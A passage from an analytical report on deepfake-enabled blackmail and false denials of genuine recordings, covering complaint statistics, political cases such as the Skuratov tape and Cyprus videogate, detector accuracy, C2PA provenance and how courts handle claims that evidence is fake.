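| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
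| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People in their twenties complain most often, but older people lose far more money per complaint. These averages include people who paid nothing, so they don't show how many people paid. An average of $330 could mean everyone paid $330 or one person in ten paid $3,300.

Losses are also a poor measure of harm to the youngest targets, who have little money to take. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion.

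### The figure of 36,000 complaints in Iraq

CaraComp's *Deepfake Attacks* (2026) reports 36,000 blackmail complaints in Iraq, compared with only 909 police cases. Figures from outside the rich English-speaking countries are much needed, but the complaint figure is shaky. CaraComp, which sells facial comparison software, took it from another website's copy of a Shafaq News report and cites no official document.

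The complaints went to Ameen, a reporting platform that Iraq's National Security Service launched in December 2025. According to Shafaq News' *Iraq acts on cybercrimes with new minutes-access system* (2025), the platform takes reports of online extortion and other cybercrimes, so some of the 36,000 complaints may not involve blackmail. A different agency, the Interior Ministry, handled the 909 cases in 2026. The gap between the two numbers could come from complaints about other crimes, duplicates, or cases that the National Security Service investigated itself. CaraComp treats the gap as a sign that victims stay quiet, although the people behind the larger figure had all filed complaints.

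Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes an Interior Ministry spokesman's count of 864 extortion cases, 763 of them involving women. In Australia, most people who report sextortion are male. The difference may reflect who reports as well as who is threatened, and it suggests that young men on Australian dating apps and women in Iraq face rather different crimes. The figures do not separate fabricated images from real ones.

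Official counts of extortion in Iraq are probably too low. Shafaq News' *Najaf security detains two for blackmailing women online* reports that officials themselves believe cases are undercounted because women fear stigma and retaliation. In the Kurdistan region, 226 women filed complaints about online violence of any kind in 2024. KirkukNow's *21% Experienced Cyberviolence* reports that local women's organizations consider this far below the real number of cases.

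### Why people pay over images they know are fake

A target who knows an image is fake can still expect other people to believe it. Annabelle Chow, a clinical psychologist whom Cabael interviewed, said that anxious victims often pay for this reason. She added that even people who regard the image as fake may feel some doubt or judge the person in it. In the model, the first worry concerns *q*, the credibility of the material, and the second concerns *S*, the residual harm. Sam's fear that nobody would believe him was about *q*. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that the second worry is reasonable too, since viewers who had accepted a warning still thought worse of the official in the video.

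Threateners also try to stop targets from thinking. eSafety describes messages with countdowns, which create panic and force quick decisions. Threats may also arrive sooner now. An NCMEC staff member told Axios that blackmail of children had become much faster by late 2023, whereas earlier cases had gone on for days or even years. A threatener who fabricates a picture doesn't have to win the target's trust and wait for a real one.

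The people whose reaction the target fears are the best source of information about *q*, but a short deadline leaves little time to ask them. Shame can also keep the target from asking, and the FBI observes that shame and fear often prevent people from seeking help. Joel stopped paying only after talking to his brother, and wished he had done so sooner.

One of the threatening messages that targets sent to eSafety reads "IM THE ONLY ONE WHO CAN SHARE AND DELETE THIS". That may be true of a genuine picture that the target sent to one person, but it is false of a forgery, because anyone with the right app can make another. A frightened person may not notice the difference, and so may pay a forger as though he held the only copy.

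EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, describes men in Iraq who threaten to publish an incriminating photo of a woman unless she does what they want. The photo may be AI-manipulated, and many people regard its publication as an attack on the family's honor. OECD's *AI-Powered Telegram Bots Generate Fake Nude Images* (2023) recorded warnings in Iraq that such images could lead to more "honor crimes", meaning violence by relatives against someone they accuse of disgracing them. The summary identifies no killing that followed a fake image.

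The fear would be enough for a blackmailer. If a woman thinks that release could get her killed, then *L*, the additional loss if the audience believes the material, is so large that even a one in twenty chance of belief may be too much to risk. She also cannot safely ask her relatives whether they would believe her, because they are the people she fears. She therefore largely loses the usual advantage of an innocent target, who can warn her audience in advance without confessing to anything.

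Shafaq News' *The new blackmail in Iraq* describes cloned voices that appear to confess to something, so blackmailers there don't need a picture either. The principal's forged recording would be the same kind of material, though the most her board can do is dismiss her.

### What happens after payment or refusal

NCMEC and eSafety both advise that paying rarely stops blackmail, and eSafety adds that scammers often come back for more. Joel's case fits this advice. If it is generally true, *s*, the chance of release after payment, is often not much lower than *r*, and most payments are a waste of money. However, a blackmailer can demand more money without releasing the video, and may keep it private for as long as Joel pays, much as Leppämäki's model predicts.

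It is less clear how often extortionists release material when the target refuses. Senders of the mass emails never do, because they have no material. The cases with fabricated images differ. John refused, and the only release in his story came before the threat. The Russian borrower's relatives and colleagues repeatedly received fakes.

The different outcomes may reflect different kinds of threatener. Someone who threatens hundreds of strangers on a dating app gains nothing from punishing one who refuses, because the other targets won't hear about it and the time is better spent on the next person. A debt collector pursuing one borrower may expect each release to increase the pressure. A former partner who wants revenge might release the image even after payment. An average across all of them would therefore be of limited use to someone who has just been threatened.

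Complaint figures would also give a misleading average, because the people who complain are not typical. Suppose that 1,000 people refuse to pay and that threateners expose 50 of them. If 40 percent of the exposed people report it, but only 2 percent of the others do, the authorities receive 20 complaints from people who were exposed and 19 from people who were not. About half of the complaints then involve exposure, although only 5 percent of the people who refused were exposed.

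A similar problem affects the advice about payment. Someone who pays once and is then left alone has little reason to tell anybody, particularly if talking would reveal the secret. Of the four men Cabael's newspaper contacted, only Joel, who paid repeatedly, had filed a police report. Agencies therefore probably see a disproportionate share of cases in which the blackmailer broke a promise after being paid, as well as cases in which the material was released.

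In the model, the value of paying depends on *r* − *s*. Complaints are likely to overstate both numbers, so the difference estimated from them could be too high or too low. The advice not to pay may still be right, because it also rests on the facts that a payment marks the victim as someone who pays and that the forger can make another image.

### Whether anyone escapes by calling a genuine image fake

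By every account, John and the other targets in Singapore and Russia who called the images fake were telling the truth. None of these cases shows a target escaping a threat by calling genuine material fake.

A successful lie of this kind would be hard to detect. A man who persuaded his wife that a real video of him was a deepfake would have no reason to tell a journalist the truth. If he told the FBI the same lie, his complaint would be counted among the 1,764 that mention AI. A few of those complaints may concern genuine images. Official figures don't measure how many people lie successfully, so the number could be anywhere from zero to fairly large.

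Each publicized case of blackmail with a fake makes it more plausible to lie that a real picture is fake. An adult who once sent a nude to a stranger can now tell friends that a scammer made it from a profile photo, and friends who have read about such scams may well believe this. The lie then spares the target the embarrassment of having sent the picture, but not the harm that remains even when people think it is fake.

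Offenders' behavior offers some indirect evidence about whether genuine images have lost their value. eSafety and NCMEC both describe offenders who still invent a character, flirt with the target and persuade them to send a real picture. This effort would be pointless if fakes brought in as much money, so either genuine images still bring in more or many offenders have not yet changed their habits. The Canadian tipline's warning suggests that more offenders now think a real picture isn't worth the extra work. This may be because targets have become less afraid of genuine images, as blackmail inflation predicts, but it could equally be because fakes have become so quick to make.

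## Political cases of forged scandals and denied recordings

Unlike complaint figures, political cases often have a known outcome, because reporters usually follow what happens after someone releases compromising material about a politician. Governments and political rivals were threatening to expose people long before AI, and some forged the material when that took actors and a film crew.

### The Skuratov tape

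In late 1998, Russia's prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, began secretly investigating whether a Swiss company, Mabetex, had bribed Kremlin officials to win construction contracts. *The Kremlin's Noose* (Knight, 2024) recounts that on February 1, 1999, President Boris Yeltsin's chief of staff showed Skuratov a video of a naked man who looked like him in bed with two prostitutes. The chief of staff suggested that Skuratov resign "because of health reasons", and he wrote a resignation letter.

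After a few weeks in a hospital, he changed his mind. Only the upper house of parliament, the Federation Council, could remove him, and he expected its support. State television broadcast the tape in mid-March, and the Council, whose members had received copies, voted 142 to 6 to keep him.

Yeltsin tried to use the tape as leverage even after it had been on television, when the threat to release it should have been useless. He told Skuratov that nobody would show the film publicly again if Skuratov resigned. Skuratov signed another resignation letter, dated April 5. According to *Public Prosecutor Caught in a Trap* (Dikun, 1999), the Kremlin promised him an exit without scandal and let him finish several prominent cases first.

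The deal collapsed because neither side trusted the other. Skuratov kept looking for Russian officials' money in Switzerland, while the Kremlin had the security service find the women and take their statements. Dikun thinks Skuratov discovered this and concluded that the blackmail would continue. On April 1, Skuratov said on television that he had sent Yeltsin details of officials' Swiss bank accounts. Yeltsin suspended him the next day. In the model of when a target pays, Skuratov had raised his estimate of *s*, the chance of release after compliance, because the Kremlin was visibly collecting more material.

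The tape's authenticity is still disputed. Skuratov has always denied that he was the man in it, according to The Independent. Vladimir Putin, then head of the security service, announced on television that an examination had identified Skuratov, but did not say who had made the video. Yuri Chaika, who took over as acting prosecutor general, also vouched for the tape. Neither man was a neutral judge, since the affair helped Putin become Yeltsin's successor and Chaika get Skuratov's job.

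It took more than the tape to end Skuratov's career, though people often cite it as proof that kompromat can end one. The Council refused three times to dismiss him before doing so on April 19, 2000, by 133 votes to 10, as Lambroschini (2000) reported in *Russia* that day. (Knight dates the dismissal to August 1999, but the report from the day of the vote is probably right.) By then, the governors who sat in the Council had known about the tape for over a year, but Yeltsin had left office and Putin had just won the presidency, so they no longer gained anything by protecting an enemy of the Kremlin.

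In 1999, the broadcast mostly aroused sympathy for Skuratov and anger at Yeltsin's hypocrisy. Officials then added a more serious accusation, that people under investigation had paid for the prostitutes as a bribe. This gave Yeltsin a legal reason to suspend Skuratov. In the model's terms, *L* (the additional loss if the audience believes the material) was too small with the sex alone, so the Kremlin added an accusation of a crime.

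### What Sukarno is supposed to have said

According to a popular story, the Soviet security service (KGB) filmed Indonesia's first president, Sukarno, with women who posed as flight attendants. When the Russians showed him the film, he was delighted and asked for extra copies. If the story is true, the threat failed because Sukarno didn't expect the film's release to hurt him.

The evidence for the story is poor. Cavanaugh, in *The CIA and KGB Both Tried to Blackmail This World Leader*, takes it from a CNN article that prefaces the request for copies with "legend has it". CNN places the encounter in the 1960s, while other accounts have the KGB working on such stories as early as 1957. In Washingtonian's *We Go So You Don't Have To* (2009), a list of claims from a talk at a spy museum, the flight attendants work for the American airline Pan Am, and Sukarno wants the copies to show his people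 how virile he is. The story illustrates a target without shame well, but it is weak evidence that such a target ever defeated the KGB.

An American plan to forge a similar film is better documented because one of the CIA officers involved, Joseph Burkholder Smith, described it in a 1976 memoir. Secrecy News' *Indonesia and CIA Pornography* (2001) quotes his account. The CIA first searched existing pornographic films for someone who could pass as Sukarno. When that failed, it planned to make a full-face mask of him and have an actor wear it.

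Smith knew that Sukarno's affairs "didn't disturb Indonesians too much", so the film was meant to suggest something worse, that a Soviet woman had outwitted him. Like the Kremlin in the Skuratov case, the CIA wanted an accusation that its audience would care about. Smith wrote that he never tried to use the result, and Cavanaugh found no evidence that anyone distributed the film.

The CIA had more success with a written rumor than with the film. According to Smith, newspapers around the world repeated the story that a Soviet agent had trapped Sukarno, and in March 1958 a serious British quarterly listed it among the causes of a revolt in Indonesia. Despite Cavanaugh's title, the forgers were not attempting blackmail, since nothing suggests that they planned to show Sukarno the film and demand something.

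A target's lack of shame didn't protect him if his audience disapproved. In 1961, the KGB photographed a British member of parliament, Anthony Courtney, in bed with his Moscow tour guide. It later tried to make him stop criticizing Soviet diplomats in Parliament. When he refused, the KGB sent the pictures, which were genuine, to his colleagues and business associates, and a satirical magazine published them. Courtney was as defiant as Sukarno supposedly was, but he lost his seat at the next election.

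### Forged scandals with and without a demand

Most well-known political forgeries are smears, released without a prior demand. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) repeatedly refers to the case of Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Fake pornographic material of her circulated during an election campaign. Despite the article's title, this seems to have been a smear and not sextortion, because there is no sign that anyone demanded something in exchange for withholding the material.

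The article argues that a sexual fake can still be coercive by frightening women out of public life. That is plausible, but it puts the target in a different position. Hunter could not have bought silence. She could only deny the material and carry on, and she still sits in the Assembly. A denial could not undo all the harm, and the article mentions consequences for her safety as well as her reputation.

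Deepfakes of women who report on repression in China are harder to classify. A reporter who finds fake sexual images of herself online may receive no demand, but she can guess that whoever made them wants her to stop. Showing that the images are fake protects her credibility with readers but also draws attention to them. The images may also deter other women from doing the same work, so the forger may get some of what he wants even if she continues.

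In 2024, ministers and members of parliament in Singapore received extortion letters with manipulated images of themselves. Each letter was less threatening because many politicians had received one. They could compare the letters, go to the police together and tell the public about the scheme before any images were released. If an image then appeared, people would already have an explanation for it. By contrast, Joel, the Singaporean student who paid blackmailers over a fake video, knew of nobody else in his position.

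Forgeries about public business usually come without a demand too. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, mention a fake recording from September 2023 in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a Slovak party, appeared to discuss with a journalist how to rig the coming election. Someone who wants a politician to lose has little reason to offer silence, because he benefits from releasing the forgery. The politician would also find any such offer hard to believe. Political rivals are therefore more likely to release a forgery than to use it for blackmail, unless they want something only the politician can give them, such as a vote or a resignation.

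### Politicians who called real material fake

Goldstein and Lohn also list politicians who dismissed real recordings as fake. Jim Fouts, then mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", even though experts had confirmed that they were real. He won reelection in 2019. We can't tell whether voters believed him or didn't mind what he had said. Schiff and colleagues faced the same uncertainty in their experiments on denial.

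Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". This denial was harder to maintain because the police had acted in front of crowds with phones. As Goldstein and Lohn point out, evidence against a false denial is easy to find when an event has many witnesses. Dastis was also defending his government's police rather than his own conduct, so he had less to lose personally if nobody believed him.

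Both men made their denials in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes. Later politicians can blame AI specifically. In 2023, an Indian politician said that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-generated. Research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic, but a politician in this position can keep disputing the others.

In October 2016, Donald Trump apologized within hours of the release of a recording in which he boasted about groping women. A year later, he reportedly suggested that the recording was not authentic. In September 2025, he said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI, although White House staff had already explained it as maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI. In both cases, his claim contradicted what he or his staff had already said. Falsely calling a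 recording fake works only if the person and everyone who speaks for them say so from the beginning.

A politician can also let other people issue the denial. Goldstein and Lohn expect this to attract less attention but to be safer, since the politician himself hasn't told a lie that could be exposed.

### Rumors of AI in Cyprus

In January 2026, an account on X posted a secretly filmed video about the finances of the Cypriot president's 2023 election campaign. MedDMO, a European project on disinformation, describes the case in its report *The #videogate incident* (2026). The video showed the director of the president's office, a former energy minister and the head of a large company apparently discussing undisclosed arrangements with foreign investors. Rumors soon spread that AI had generated the video. MedDMO does not attribute the rumors to anyone who appears in it.

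Local fact-checkers examined the video with detection software before the rumors took hold. They found no sign of AI manipulation in the footage of the three Cypriots. They could not check the investors, whose voices the makers had distorted, and the narrator's voice was probably synthetic. The account belonged to an "Emily Thompson", whom the fact-checkers could not link to any real person. She had published dozens of opinion articles, and her profile picture was apparently AI-generated.

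People who wanted to dismiss the video therefore had several reasons to do so. But the director of the president's office resigned, and the president's wife stepped down as head of a charitable fund. Officials had also denied that the president had any contact with the businessman after the election, and the fact-checkers found this denial inaccurate. Unlike a general claim that anything could be AI, the denial was about events, so it could be checked against other evidence.

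The fact-checkers had only an edited version, and genuine footage can mislead if an editor removes the context. By April, investigators had obtained the complete, hours-long recording. A Cypriot newspaper reported that Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence company, was behind the operation and had agreed to hand over about 30 hours of material. Black Cube said its client was a private company but refused to name it. It is much harder to claim that AI made a short clip once a known firm offers hours of original footage.

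### Actual and imagined deepfakes in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* compares reactions to a fake recording with reactions to a false claim that a real one was fake. The fake recording was of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan. In the real one, the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men gave controversial opinions about Sudan's 2018 revolution and its leading politicians. In July 2023, Ardol posted a statement blaming AI. He argued that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that software could now imitate even the dead.

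The study classified around 100 of the most-liked comments under each post. Of the 105 comments on Ardol's statement, 91 percent rejected his explanation and two accepted it. Of the 106 comments under a post that presented the al-Burhan recording as real, 82 percent expressed distrust and ten accepted the post. In this small comparison, more commenters believed the forgery than the false denial. But the figures don't measure quite the same thing, because someone could distrust the al-Burhan post while believing the recording.

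The commenters had very different reasons for their distrust. The most common objection to Ardol's statement, about 35 percent of the reasons given, was that AI could not have produced the recording because it contained inside jokes, local slang and people talking over each other. Other commenters cited his reputation or told him to stand by his words, and a few said he was too unimportant for anyone to forge a recording of him. With the al-Burhan recording, only about 10 percent of the reasons concerned signs of fabrication. Most concerned the person who posted it, the accuracy of the accusation or support for the army.

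Ardol's denial therefore failed partly because his audience thought AI was still too crude, a reason that disappears as voice software improves. His bad reputation would still have counted against him. The study can't separate these influences, and its sample is skewed. People who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than people who only read them, and the study left out comments containing profanity, which may have been some of the angriest.

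Sudan also has a case where doubt harmed the person in the footage. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, who leads the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that any video of him was AI-generated. Some versions of the rumor held that the videos showed a twin or a humanoid robot. The Sudanese fact-checking organization Beam Reports ran a survey in which 378 people had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead, and only 53 percent of them believed it was real. This is the reverse of the liar's dividend, because Hemedti needed people to believe the videos were real, while many of his enemies preferred to believe they were fake.

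In March 2024, someone made a fake recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians and disclosed that it was AI-generated. Other people and national television later shared it as authentic. The disclosure did not protect the people depicted in the recording once copies circulated without it.

### What incident databases can count

A few memorable cases can't show how common forged scandals and denied recordings are. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database to collect cases systematically. The database covers incidents since 2017 and records how widely each item spread, how the target responded and whether news reports linked it to any real harm.

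The database began with videos and images, mainly from the United States, which the team found through English-language news and social media. It left out audio at first, so neither the al-Burhan recording nor the Ardol recording would have qualified. It also includes satire, educational videos and crude edits made without AI, so not every entry is a malicious deepfake.

The database has a more basic limit for studying blackmail, which is that it can only include items that have attracted public attention. If a politician receives a forged video with a demand and complies, there is no public incident to record. The database might show how often the targets of public fakes respond, but it can't show what share of politicians give in to private threats. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tie political harm to a single deepfake, because voters see so many other messages.

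### What the outcomes depended on

Political support mattered a great deal, but it was unreliable. Skuratov's supporters kept him in office while his investigation was useful to them and dismissed him when it no longer was, and Courtney's voters did not re-elect him.

Stigma mattered at least as much as belief. Skuratov disputed his tape, but the governors could back him without deciding whether it was real. The Sukarno legend is about a man whose audience admired sexual conquest, and it is hard to imagine the same story about a woman president in the 1960s. The fakes of Hunter and of reporters covering China rely on this difference in how men and women are judged. However, the experiment with a fictitious politician found that explicit deepfakes did more damage to men. It may not contradict the cases of Hunter and the reporters, because it measured opinions of the politician after one viewing,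 while their cases also involve harassment and fears for safety.

Independent evidence did the most to discredit the denials. It contradicted Dastis and helped settle the Cyprus case, while Fouts faced only recordings and expert opinions about them. But these cases differ in too many ways to show how much any one condition contributed. Fouts, for example, was also a mayor who had already been elected several times.

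The published cases also make exposure threats look less effective than they are. Nextgov's *What to Do When the Russian Government Wants to Blackmail You* (2019) reports that many Russian activists and opposition figures have given in, and that some quietly stopped speaking out. In the early Cold War, the KGB compromised the French ambassador in Moscow, Maurice Dejean, and kept the material in reserve. France found out only because a defector told the British. Successful denials are also missing from the published cases, as they are from complaint figures.

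Skuratov's case nearly disappeared in the same way. Yeltsin immediately accepted his first resignation letter, and if Skuratov had not changed his mind in the hospital, the public record would show that he resigned in February 1999 because of poor health.

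## How courts, forensic checks and provenance records separate real from fake

In the political cases, false denials usually failed when someone could compare them with other evidence. A blackmail target has less time. If the blackmailer gives her until tonight, a test that takes three weeks may clear her name later, but it can't help her decide whether to pay. People can check a recording by examining the file, reading a signed record of its origin, or comparing what it shows with other evidence.

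### Examining the file

Editing and AI generation can leave traces in a file, such as flicker between frames, odd patterns in the pixels, or metadata (stored details such as the date and device) that contradicts what is claimed about the file. Experts look for these traces by hand, and detection software trained on known fakes looks for them automatically.

Detectors do best on fakes similar to those they were trained on. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, lists a detector that scored about 99 percent on controlled test sets but only 80 to 81 percent on a set called WildDeepfake. This score, known as AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

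Detector scores drop much further on recent AI video. In *DF26* (2026), a benchmark published in September, two detectors that had scored 94.3 and 92.3 on an older test scored 49.8 and 63.1 on the new videos. Videos generated from a still image were harder for both software and people to detect than videos generated from a written description. This is bad for blackmail targets because a forger can easily start from someone's profile photo.

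Commercial detection tools also have weaknesses. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), those figures were markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on real political deepfakes and found some of the tools notably weak. The tools also accept different kinds of files. One mainly checks faces for identity verification, so it would be no use for the school principal's audio recording.

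Suppose the school board had an audio detector as good as the better of the two in *DF26*. A score of 63 is consistent with catching 35 percent of fakes while wrongly flagging 20 percent of genuine recordings. In the earlier example where forgery is common, the board starts out 18 percent sure that the recording is genuine. That should rise to 21 percent if the detector passes the recording and fall to 11 percent if the detector flags it. The hypothetical detector in that example, which caught nine in ten forgeries and never flagged a genuine recording, raised the figure to 69 percent when it passed the recording.

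Poor recording quality makes detectors less reliable. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, warns that they can flag authentic material as fake because of compression, resizing or difficult recording conditions. Secret recordings often have these flaws, so a guilty target may be able to use a false alarm to claim that a real recording is fake. A forger can also lower the quality on purpose, which is enough to defeat most open-source detectors, according to a benchmark cited in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*.

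A full forensic examination can do better, but Dashti notes that it is often slow and expensive and may require the original file, the device and platform records. A blackmail target usually has only the copy the blackmailer sent her. She can run that copy through an online detector before the deadline, but if the image is sexual, she would have to upload it to a company she may know nothing about.

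Some companies also exploit frightened people who want expert help. In October 2026, a US federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency. The FTC accuses the company of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end sextortion attacks, and of charging thousands of dollars for services it didn't provide (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026). The case is still open, but if the allegations are true, some victims lost more to the company than the average sextortion victim loses to the blackmailer.

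### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that uses C2PA records details such as the device, the time and any edits, then signs them with a cryptographic key. Software can later check whether anyone has altered the file or the record.

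Dashti explains that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer or the device is trustworthy, or that the event happened as the recording suggests. Someone could stage a scene in front of a camera that signs its recordings, or point the camera at a screen playing a fake.

Anyone can also remove the record, and WhatsApp strips metadata from files by default, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. They describe adoption in 2026 as low, with support from some camera makers, editing tools and platforms.

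Provenance records do little for innocent targets, because nobody can produce a signed original of a conversation that never happened. The principal would benefit only if the forged file still carried a mark from the AI tool that made it. C2PA has a label for AI-generated media, and if the file still had one, she could find it in minutes. Since February 2026, India has required platforms to label synthetic media and embed permanent markers in it, and since August, the European Union has required people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it. But a blackmailer who is already committing a serious crime is unlikely to obey a labeling rule.

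Someone threatening to release a genuine tape could use its provenance record to make the tape more convincing. But they also have a good reason to remove the record, since details of the device and the time of recording could help the police find them.

### How far to believe an unsigned recording

Darapaneni and colleagues extend their model of the liar's dividend to include signed recordings. They assume that a forger cannot fake a signature, so the question is how likely an unsigned recording is to be genuine if it has passed a detector. Let *m* be the share of recordings in circulation that are fake, *g* the share of genuine recordings that are signed, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *e* the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. In this notation, the probability that the recording is genuine is

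(1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *e*) / [(1 − *m*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *e*) + *m*(1 − *d*)].

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recordings, 3,000 are fake. A detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, 6,650 genuine recordings and 300 fakes pass, so a recording that passes is 96 percent likely to be genuine. If people sign 90 percent of the genuine recordings, only 700 genuine recordings are unsigned, and 665 of them pass, along with the same 300 fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is then only 69 percent likely to be genuine.

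The right-hand column of the next table applies the formula to a detector that only guesses, which is roughly how one detector performed on *DF26*.

| Share of genuine recordings that are signed | Belief with the good detector | Belief with a detector that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 70% |
| Half | 92% | 54% |
| 90% | 69% | 19% |

Signing therefore makes unsigned recordings less believable, even genuine ones. Darapaneni and colleagues consider this a strength of the system, because it gives honest people a reason to sign. They expect that political campaigns will eventually sign every recording they want people to believe. Signing would also contribute to blackmail inflation, because a blackmailer's unsigned tape would be less believable even if the number of fakes didn't increase.

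The effect should be weaker for blackmail than the table suggests, because *g* should be the value for the same kind of recording. If news organizations sign 90 percent of their footage but people who record others secretly sign almost none of theirs, a missing signature on a secret tape is very little evidence that the tape is fake. Dashti similarly concludes that in court a missing provenance record is ordinarily neutral and matters only if the recording should reasonably have had one.

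A school board might not make this distinction. If its members come to expect signatures on the videos they see every day, a guilty principal could claim that a real recording would have been signed.

### Why a leaked email archive is harder to deny than a tape

The oldest check is to compare the material with other evidence. Investigators can check whether the room in a video exists, whether the weather matches the date, and whether a witness remembers the meeting. Phone records can show whether two people were in contact. Dashti notes that international courts judge the authenticity of call records by whether they carry the phone company's markings, fit the timeline and have a documented history.

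This kind of check can succeed where a detector fails, because it doesn't depend on how well someone made the file. But it usually establishes only that the surrounding events happened. If the principal met the parent on a Tuesday afternoon, a forger who knows about the meeting can set his invented conversation there, and her calendar will appear to support the fake.

A forger also has to choose how specific to be. If a recording mentions a date and a place, the target may be able to prove that she was elsewhere. Leaving those details out removes that defense, but it also gives the audience fewer reasons to believe the recording.

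Corroboration is the easiest check for a target to start before a deadline. Within an hour, she can look at her bank statement, her phone's location history and her old messages, and call anyone who was with her. An employer or a husband normally sees only the records she chooses to show, so a guilty target can leave out the ones that incriminate her.

A leaked intimate recording often contains very little that can be checked. It may show two people in a plain room at an unknown time, with no payment, signature or third person. If the other person in the recording stays silent or supports the denial, strangers have only the file to judge by, and AI can now fake such a file. A spouse may still recognize a scar or a piece of furniture that no forger would know about, so the recording is easier to deny to strangers than to people who know the target well.

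A leaked email archive contains thousands of claims about flights, invoices, meetings and other outside events that can be checked, and the people who received the messages have their own copies. Many mail servers also automatically add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, so an archive may contain signatures that its owner never thought about.

Suppose the board is 18 percent sure that an archive is genuine and starts checking details. In a real archive, 95 percent of the details are correct, while a forger gets only 30 percent right. One correct detail should make the board 41 percent sure. Five should make it about 99 percent sure, if each detail is an independent test.

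Other emails from the same account might not be independent evidence that a disputed one is real. Someone who has broken into the account can insert one forged message among the real ones and get every detail right. Checking five other emails would then make the forgery look more trustworthy than it should. The best check is to compare the disputed email with the copy in the recipient's inbox, which an innocent target can request immediately if the recipient is friendly.

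### How courts treat claims that evidence is fake

Courts can order people to hand over files and records, but they work slowly. They also have to decide how much attention to give a party's objection that a recording might be a deepfake. Dashti calls this objection "synthetic doubt" and proposes a three-stage process for handling it at the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and similar offenses.

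Whoever offers the recording would first explain where it came from and how they preserved it. The objector would then have to give a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing original, inconsistent versions, or a detector alert for a particular face or stretch of sound. Saying that AI can fake videos would not be enough. The judges would choose a response that fits the importance of the recording and the seriousness of the doubt. They could order disclosure, hear an expert, ask for corroboration, give the recording less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

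Dashti answers the objection that a defendant should not have to prove anything by saying that someone challenging evidence only has to identify a reason for a closer look, and the prosecution must still prove guilt. The court already requires defendants to announce an alibi in advance without making them prove their innocence. Dashti would also ask less of the challenger when the other side controls the original file.

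This approach would stop the weakest denials, but a guilty person facing an anonymous tape could often pass the test. A missing original and an unknown source are real grounds for doubt, but they are typical of both genuine blackmail material and forgeries. The proposal is also untested, since no chamber of the court has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

In 2023, an American judge rejected Tesla's argument that a recorded interview with the company's head, Elon Musk, might be a deepfake. The case, mentioned in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, was a lawsuit over the failure of a semiautomatic vehicle. The judge reasoned that accepting the argument would let famous people say what they liked in public and then avoid responsibility for it. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about what he had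 said.

Someone who lies to a school board about a recording risks only her job, which she may expect to lose anyway if she tells the truth. If she tells the same lie in court, she risks a perjury charge, and that risk can discourage her from lying even when no detector is used.

Authorities can also be too quick to decide that a recording is a deepfake. The Academy of Social Sciences gives the example of Raffaella Spone, an American mother falsely accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. If a guilty blackmail target blames a particular person for forging a genuine recording, that person may suffer for it.

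### Trust in institutions, and families that have to judge alone

Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from genuine recordings, but argues that the best protection is institutional rather than digital. In his view, people have never trusted images by themselves. They believed a photograph because a newspaper, a court or an archive vouched for it, and they can go on doing so when software can produce any image. He discusses the role of fakery in audiovisual media over centuries in a podcast interview, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025).

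The argument fits the secretly filmed video in Cyprus, where fact-checkers and investigators could examine the material and officials resigned despite rumors that AI was involved. But it assumes people trust the institutions. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that these institutions are eroding, and that a certificate of authenticity means nothing to people who distrust whoever issued it.

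A more basic objection in blackmail cases is that the target's family doesn't have to judge evidence as a court does. A husband who receives a video of his wife has no rules of evidence to follow and no obligation to hear her side before reacting. He can't order the sender to produce the original, and he may make up his mind in the first minute. If an official finding shows six months later that the video was fake, the couple may already have divorced. He knows his wife better than a court would, but if he is jealous, he may use what he knows to convince himself of the worst.

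Wilde's argument is stronger for employers, which are institutions themselves. A school board could announce that it will take no action over an anonymous recording until it has heard from the accused and looked for other evidence. If the principal knew about this rule before she was threatened, she would have less reason to pay, even if the board had no detector. The rule would also give a guilty principal more time to prepare a story, but the board could use that time to check her bank records.

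### Whether a threat with a false image is blackmail

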